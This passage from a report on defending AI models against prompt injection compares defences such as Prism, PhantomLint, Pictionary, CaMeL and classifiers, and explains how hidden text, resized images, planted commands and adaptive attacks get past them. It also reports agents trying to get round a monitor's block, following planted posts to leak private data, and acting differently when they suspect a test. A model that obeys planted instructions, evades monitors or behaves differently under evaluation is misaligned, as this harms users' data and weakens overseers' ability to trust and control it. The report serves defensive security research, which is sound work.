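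Prism corrected all five of Li's attacks. Li then made 28 more documents with different wording, amounts and hiding places, and asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 about each one. The models gave the attacker's answer all 84 times when they read ordinary extracted text, and never when they read Prism's text. However, all 28 documents used mechanisms that Prism's rules already covered, so the result is weak evidence of how Prism would perform against an attacker who searches for gaps in those rules.

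Some gaps are known. Text half a point high got past the rules, and Li has not tested whether the picture-reading step would catch it. Prism also does not yet read the text in spreadsheet charts, so the model could miss figures that a person sees. Visible text on a slide might also influence the vision-language model that transcribes it.

Removing everything outside the default view can also make an assistant less useful. A presenter may want a summary of their speaker notes, and a blind reader may depend on a picture's alt text. An operator would have to let users ask for that content.

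### Comparing the two views

A coding agent chooses its own tools for opening a file, so Prism can't easily replace the extractor. Instead, Prism can compare the extracted text with its own reconstruction and report the differences. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, and several of those contained a real difference, such as text beyond the edge of a slide.

The comparison ignores changes in the order of whole lines to keep false alarms low, so it can miss the slide whose extracted text makes the client responsible for the contractor's losses. Prism corrects that slide only when Prism itself supplies the text.

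*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a comparison tool for PDFs and web pages that checks only passages resembling instructions to an AI. The tool measures how close each passage is in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as a request for a positive review. If a passage is close enough, the tool crops that area from the rendered page and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR). It treats words that appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR result as hidden, and raises an alarm if they include the suspicious words. An article that openly quotes a malicious prompt should therefore cause no alarm.

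PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray built to test nine ways of hiding text. It wrongly flagged about one in 1,100 harmless documents. Murray also found hidden instructions in real theses, CVs and blog posts.

PhantomLint saves time by checking only suspicious passages, but this limits what it can find. A false payment term doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so the tool never compares it with the page. The tool also checks only for extra words, so it would not detect a missing footnote or a clause in the wrong order.

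A more thorough tool would compare every passage in both directions. Liu and Ming propose this as a long-term defence but have not built it. In their tests, rendering a PDF and reading it with OCR took more than 20 seconds on average, over 60 times as long as their scanner took. A full comparison could catch both the false term and the missing footnote. It would also report legitimate alt text and every OCR mistake unless someone wrote rules to exclude them.

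OCR is an imperfect substitute for a person's eyes, too. Murray found that it could read nearly white letters on a white page, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas before reading them. OCR can also miss faint text that a model might read, so the detector in *SnapGuard* (2026), designed for web agents that use screenshots, inverts the brightness of parts of the screenshot before running OCR.

### Reading only the rendered page

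An operator can avoid the comparison by drawing each page as an image and giving the model only that image. Undrawn text and false character tables then cannot reach the model. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against misleading extracted text, provided that a service uses it every time.

Gemini's website resisted all 25 gaps in shorter PDFs, but 21 of them succeeded at 120 pages. These were all 14 gaps that relied on undrawn text, false tables or replacement labels, one of the three reading-order gaps, and six of the eight font-decoding gaps. The site had probably switched to text extraction to save money.

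An operator can prevent such a switch by converting the pages to images itself before sending them to the model. This costs more, because page images take several times as many tokens as text. The model also loses the addresses behind links and the exact character codes, so it may misread a long account number.

### Previews of resized images

A picture of a page can still change when the service shrinks it. The preview that Trail of Bits recommends helps only if the software makes it from the resized image and the user's screen shows it pixel for pixel. If the browser resizes the preview again, the hidden text may disappear from the user's view.

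A correct preview can reveal a hidden instruction or small print that has become illegible. It takes little computing power, but someone has to look at it. A person who uploads one photograph might check the preview, but nobody will inspect every picture that an agent encounters on the web.

Trail of Bits prefers limiting the size of uploads, so that the system doesn't need to shrink the picture. This is less convenient for users, who must crop or resize large photographs themselves. An ordinary image program could reveal the hidden picture in the same way, so users who rely on one should check the result before uploading it.

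### Turning untrusted text into pictures

Models may also be less likely to obey an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested this in September by giving six models two harmless instructions that conflicted, such as text asking for a sentence about a cat and a picture asking for one about a dog. When the models received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was in text or in a picture. When they received both, they followed the text more often, by a factor ranging from 2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 (Kimi K2.6).

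The researchers turned this preference into a defence called Pictionary. The user's request and the operator's instructions stay as text, while software draws everything from an untrusted source as black letters on a white background.

Pictionary is meant to make a model less likely to obey instructions in a document. It draws the text that the model would otherwise have received, rather than the original file, so it does not correct a mismatch between what the model and the person see. If an extractor returns a white sentence from a PDF, Pictionary prints it in black for the model, and the model would still report a false 10-day payment term.

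To test it against determined attackers, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hired seven specialists, who spent 144 hours trying to make agents take unauthorised actions in a simulated bank. The specialists tried 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked at least once. The researchers also used two automated methods to search for further attacks, including some designed to work as pictures. They then tried the successful attacks from all three sources on six models in both forms, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked.

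| Model | Tasks compromised with text | Tasks compromised with images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Pictionary helped three of the models a lot but made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were already much harder to attack, and each improved by a single task. The defence therefore seems most useful for cheaper models, though an operator would have to test each one.

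### The cost of copying from a picture

The main drawback of Pictionary is lost precision. In a customer-service test, drawing every tool result as an image lowered the success rate by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Two models lost more on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi K2.6's stayed at 65%.

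To edit a program, an agent often has to quote the existing line exactly, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted a line that did not match anything in the file in 0.8% of its edits with text and 37.4% with images. Its overall success rate fell much less because it could try again after a failed edit.

Long numbers cause similar trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly from the images, but only 92.7% of items such as amounts, account numbers and web addresses. Many of the errors were missing or extra zeros. An agent that pays invoices should therefore check any account number it reads from an image against another source before using it.

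Copying errors could also make the defence look better than it is, because the bank test counts an attack as successful only if the stolen money goes to the right account. To check this, the researchers used a separate set of fixed attacks and also counted attempts with wrong details as successes. This raised the success rate with images by at most 6.2 percentage points, so copying errors explain only a small part of the improvement.

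Using images raised the total bill by about 26% to 55% in the customer-service and coding tests. Long documents need several images, because a single tall one may shrink until the model can't read it. On one set of long tool results, GPT-5.4 mini completed 48% of tasks with text, 28% with a single image and 49% with separate pages.

### Why the preference for text may not last

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues think models favour text because developers mainly use written examples to teach them to follow instructions. Pictures usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. To test the idea, the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training had included no attacks.

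Developers could cause the same change by accident. Training an agent to use a computer from screenshots may make it more likely to act on words in pictures, which would weaken the defence. Pictionary also offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a scanned invoice or a screenshot.

### Commands that still work in pictures

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) found that the protection also depends on what the attacker asks for. The researchers asked six models questions about 191 documents, supplying each document both as text and as page images. The documents contained one of three planted commands: add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the models obeyed, first with text and then with images.

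| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

Images helped in nearly every case, which supports the September result. The most important exception is Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that still replaced its answer 77.96% of the time. It would have seemed nearly safe in a test that used only the marker command.

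The table also understates the risk from an attacker who can try several wordings. In a further test, Liu, Xu and colleagues put the command on a page of its own and allowed up to eight versions of it. For Qwen, the difference between text and images shrank from 37 percentage points to 3 for the marker command, and the format command worked every time in both forms. Gemini showed a similar pattern for these two commands. GPT-5-nano still followed commands in images much less often than commands in text.

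Small or blurred type offers some protection. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels made Qwen follow the replacement command more than 25 percentage points more often, and so did widening the page image. But the setting with the smallest type and narrowest page also made Qwen's ordinary answers less accurate.

Even at normal settings, Qwen scored only 62% as high with images as with text on questions that required combining information from two parts of a document. GPT-5-nano scored 89% as high, and the other four models lost little or nothing.

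### Reading a command without obeying it

A model might ignore a command in a picture because it can't read the command. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this by asking three of the models to copy the planted command and, separately, to identify the requested action. With images, Gemini correctly copied 91% of the marker commands and identified the requested action for 91%, but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied 52% and identified the action for 64%, but obeyed none.

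When the user gave permission to follow the command in the document, Gemini obeyed it every time, whether the command was in text or in an image. The page had not changed, so poor legibility can't explain why Gemini had ignored the command before.

In a further test, Qwen obeyed the marker and format commands in 71% of cases when given the original text and in 1% when given page images. When the researchers converted the images back to text with OCR, it obeyed in 42% of cases, even though the OCR had introduced errors. A service that renders a page and then runs OCR can remove hidden text, but it loses most of the protection of giving the model an image.

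The researchers also examined where Qwen stores a command. When they blocked the rest of the model from using the tokens at the command's position, commands in text stopped working completely. In images, the marker command's success rate fell only from 53% to 47% and the format command's from 79% to 76%, because the vision encoder had already spread the command across the page's other visual tokens. A filter would therefore have to paint over the command's words before the encoder processes the page.

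### Why matching views are not enough

Software that rebuilds or compares views can remove only what differs between them. If a dishonest supplier prints an instruction to the AI on an invoice in ordinary black type, the instruction appears both on the page and in the extracted text, so even a perfect comparison tool would let the invoice through. It would also miss a fake product review that leads a shopping agent to add something to the basket, or a printed note that misdirects a robot.

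Forcing the attacker to use visible text still helps if a person looks at the page, because a clerk, for example, might notice a strange sentence on an invoice. It helps much less with agents that read hundreds of web pages on their own. For those agents, the remaining protection has to come from training the model to ignore planted instructions and limiting what it is allowed to do.

These tools miss perturbed photographs for another reason. The person and the model receive the same pixels, so a preview shows an ordinary product and OCR finds no hidden words. The difference arises inside the vision encoder, after the last point where software could compare two versions of the file. Re-rendering the page doesn't help, because the new image keeps most of the photograph's altered colour values.

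A checking tool would have to compare what the person sees with the model's interpretation. It could use a second model to describe the photograph, but perturbations that mislead one model often mislead others. The second model might therefore make the same mistake, and the tool would report a match.

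## Defences for when the model still reads hostile content

Suppose a user gives an agent a photograph of a conference poster and asks it to add the event to their calendar. The agent can read the calendar, add events and send email. The service shrinks the photograph, which reveals a written instruction to email the whole calendar to an outside address, much as in Trail of Bits' demonstration. Even after the model receives this instruction, training may lead it to ignore it, a classifier may flag it, the system's design may prevent the agent from sending the email, or the user may refuse permission.

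### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers give the model practice tasks in which a web page, email or file contains a planted instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying that instruction. Anthropic uses simulated web pages for this. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to search for successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

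OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. In another test, agents doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board whose posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

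In the calendar example, a well-trained model would treat the hidden line as part of the poster and add only the event. But the user uploaded the photograph, so the line arrives inside the user's own message, where genuine requests normally appear. The model therefore has to work out whose words it is reading. Pictionary can't help here, because the hostile content is already a picture.

Training makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts like those in OpenAI's test would expect about two successes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, at which the attacker would expect about 29.

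### Classifiers that look for attacks

A classifier is a separate model that inspects content before it reaches the main one. Anthropic's browser extension uses classifiers to look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. To catch the calendar attack, a classifier would have to inspect the shrunken photograph, since the full-size one shows only a poster.

Another kind of classifier monitors the agent's actions. OpenAI monitors every Astra session that uses tools, and says this takes significant computing power. It built the system to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but a similar monitor could detect that a request to add one event had led to an email containing a whole calendar, regardless of how the attacker had hidden the instruction.

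Classifiers that scan ordinary web content can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection on about one page in 124,000. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pages, it would raise about 124 false alarms for each page with a confirmed injection. A developer can reduce the false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

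A classifier can also switch a user to a weaker model. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards hand tasks that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback. A user who chose Fable for its resistance to attacks may therefore not get that resistance throughout a task.

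### Limiting what hostile content can cause

Developers can also design a system on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. The simplest way is to remove tools. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted content, it can access private data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The calendar agent has all three. If the developer removed its email tool, it could still read the poster and add the event. The developer would also have to stop it from inviting guests, because an invitation can carry text to an outside address.

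CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows the agent to keep its tools. It divides the work between two models:

1. A *privileged model* sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that reads the event details from the photograph and adds them to the calendar.
2. A *quarantined model* reads the photograph and fills in the title, date and place. It has no tools.
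3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks those records against rules the operator has set.

The hidden line may fool the quarantined model completely, but the program contains no step that sends an email. The most the attacker can do is put a false title, date or place in the calendar.

The records of where values came from matter when the task does involve email. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Friday's appointments to the organiser named on the poster. The program then contains an email step, and the attacker can try to supply the address. The software has recorded that the address came from an untrusted picture and that the appointments are private, so it can apply a rule to block the email or ask the user first.

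Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended system, which completed 84%. An operator also has to write and maintain the rules. The guarantees cover the agent's actions and where data goes, but they don't make a summary accurate. If the quarantined model reads a false payment term in a supplier's PDF, CaMeL will pass it on.

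The design is harder to apply to agents that work from screenshots. A rule can easily distinguish "send email" from "add event", but the agents that Guo and colleagues tested could only tap, type, swipe, go back, wait or stop. The same action, a tap, can open a review or buy a phone. The privileged model also can't plan each tap without knowing what is on the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues had the trusted model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can sometimes alter the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of computer use. That is a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, and many companies would probably not accept it.

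### Asking the user

A confirmation request could work well against Trail of Bits' calendar attack, which succeeded partly because no such request appeared. The user asked for one new event, so a question about emailing the calendar to a stranger should look suspicious. Confirmation is weaker when the user expects an email and only the address is wrong, or when the confirmation request itself is misleading, as in the attack on Claude Code's approval prompts.

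OpenAI measured the effect of a written policy on when the model should stop and ask for approval, such as before a purchase. The tests used realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the model did something harmful without the policy and with it.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
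| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The policy helped most with payments and with the model that made more mistakes. It did not measurably reduce data leaks by Astra, which are the harm in the calendar example. A model may fail to detect that it is about to leak data, and then nothing would prompt it to ask.

These tests also relied on the model to follow the policy, and a model that obeys an attacker may skip the question. It is safer for the software that carries out tool calls to ask it. Even then, the agent may try to get around a refusal. In another OpenAI test, after a second model blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to.

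People stop reading permission requests that appear constantly, so a good design keeps them rare. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent, Claude Code, to approved folders and network addresses cut these requests by 84% in internal use. The remaining requests are more likely to concern something that deserves attention.

### What the developers report

Most published figures combine the effects of training and classifiers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents with prompt injections, and developers then replay a selection of those attacks against new models. The table shows those results beside Anthropic's own tests. When an attacker gets several attempts at a scenario, the Gray Swan and screen-based figures count the scenario as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

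| Model | Type of test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
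| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.6 results, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, show how much the setting matters. No attack succeeded in a coding test, but attacks succeeded in most screen-based scenarios if the attacker could keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The attacker needed 200, so some scenarios must have been easy and others very hard.

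Newer Claude models do much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports the Fable 5 figure and a similar 2.09% for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Anthropic says Opus 5's resistance to injection improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

OpenAI's Gray Swan figures combine coding, computer use and other tools, so they don't show how Astra handles screenshots. The Astra system card's separate section on images measures responses to forbidden requests, not to planted instructions. The Gray Swan figures also don't prove that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra, because each company ran the test with its own safeguards and possibly a different selection of attacks.

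### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test contains attacks written without knowledge of the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

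The team's software repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best attacks to write the next batch. Some versions used the model's internal calculations, while others used reinforcement learning or had a language model rewrite the attack. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who defeated every defence they faced.

All the main types of defence did worse against the new attacks. The 12 defences included prompts that mark untrusted text, models trained to resist injection, and four classifiers. The automated search got past three of the classifiers at least about 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. These rates don't apply directly to Claude or ChatGPT, because the defences were research systems for text and several protected small open models. They do show that a low attack success rate on old attacks is poor evidence of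 safety against new ones.

Developers have responded by testing with attackers that adapt. Anthropic's browser tests use an attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. Anthropic has also included a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find successful attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

A model can overfit even to an automated attacker. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on the GPT-Red test, but only by a factor of about three on the Gray Swan attacks. The two tests count success differently, but converting the Gray Swan figures to a rate per attempt still gives a factor of only about 3.5, assuming attempts are independent. Astra probably learned some defences that work best against GPT-Red.

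The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. Astra's 8.5% attack success rate is therefore probably lower than the rate a skilled attacker would achieve by targeting Astra specifically.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and one that is more careful during tests would look safer than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These were general audits of behaviour, not injection tests, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the awareness changes the results.

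Newer models are not always better at resisting attacks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and before release it adjusted what they refuse.

### When the model honestly misperceives a picture

A shopping agent that mistakes a toy watch for an Apple Watch is not obeying an attacker, so Zhang and colleagues regard safety training as irrelevant to this kind of attack. Command classifiers and CaMeL don't correct the mistake either.

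When a perturbation makes a model write a command, as in AgentHijack, permission limits can still stop the attack, because the agent has to take an action nobody requested.

To prevent the misperception itself, a developer has to change the vision encoder, clean the picture or check the model's conclusion against something else.

### Adversarial training of the vision encoder

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Christian Schlarmann and colleagues applied this to the encoder that many open vision-language models use. They looked for a new encoder *f* that makes

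Σ max ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*₀(*x*)‖² as small as possible.

Here *f*₀ is the original encoder, the sum covers the training pictures *x*, and the maximum is over every perturbation δ that changes no colour value by more than ε. The new encoder is trained to represent the worst altered copy of a picture almost as the original encoder represented the clean picture. A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language part.

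This defence stopped nearly all attempts to use perturbations of up to 4/255 to make LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choice. It also made LLaVA less accurate on ordinary pictures. With the more robust of two encoders, LLaVA's score on general questions about photographs fell from about 75% to 68%, and its score on questions that require reading text in a picture fell from about 37% to 28%. The drop in reading text would be hard to accept in an assistant that handles invoices.

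Training also takes more computation, because the software must search for a damaging perturbation before each update. A ten-step search multiplies the computation by roughly 11.

The strongest recent attacks on commercial models allow changes of 16/255, four times the limit in that study. Most developers don't say whether they train their encoders this way. If they do, the training hasn't been enough, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, among other teams, still reported high attack success rates in 2026.

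### Cleaning the picture

*Purification* means trying to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture. Mild methods include saving the picture as a JPEG or blurring it slightly, but JPEG compression did little to weaken Jia and colleagues' attack.

Weili Nie and colleagues described a stronger method in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. The generator has learned what natural photographs look like, so it tends to restore the dog rather than the pattern that made the dog look like a cat. Early results on image classifiers were impressive, but Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) attacked the purifier and the classifier together and found that earlier tests had overestimated the protection. Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem with text.

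Purification might still stop an attacker who doesn't know that a service uses it, so it could be worthwhile for product photographs, though it requires running an image generator on every upload. It is a poor choice for documents, because enough noise to hide a perturbation also hides small print, and the generator could replace an unclear digit with a plausible wrong one.

### Certified bounds

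A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The best-known method for large images is *randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of all such noisy copies would get that answer, no perturbation smaller than

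*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

With fairly strong noise (σ = 0.5, where colour values run from 0 to 1) and 99% agreement, *R* is about 1.16. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack that changes each of the 150,528 colour values by 8/255 has a size of

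√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2.

That is more than ten times what the proof covers. Even changing every value by one step (1/255) gives a size of 1.5, which is also too large. The certificate is valid, but it does not cover the attacks that work on current assistants.

The method takes a lot of computation too. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, and their classifier was both correct and certified for perturbations up to size 0.5 on only 49% of ImageNet photographs. A vision-language model that writes free text would also need its answers reduced to fixed choices, such as "safe" or "unsafe", before anyone could count the votes.

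### Checking the answer against text or search

An approach that takes fewer resources is to compare the model's interpretation of a picture with information that the perturbation can't easily change. For example, before an assistant answers a question about a medicine, software could read the name on the packet and look it up in a drug database. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would often help, because the models named the right person when a question directed them to an article's headline. But they did not test this as a defence, and it works only if the picture contains legible text.

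The second source must also be independent of the attacker. A dishonest seller who alters a watch's photograph probably writes the product description too. Searching for the model number on the manufacturer's website gives better evidence than either. Searching with the altered photograph is worse, as Google's results for the photograph of Trump showed.

Content that fools one model may also fool another company's model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show that a single altered image led several commercial models to describe the same false scene. But if two models disagree, that is a good reason to stop a purchase and ask the user.

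Each check adds a search or another model call, and unintentional mismatches between a photograph and its description will cause some false alarms. The checks may not be worth the trouble for a $50 watch, but they probably are for a medicine, especially since an attacker can try out altered pictures on a private account and publish only one that works.
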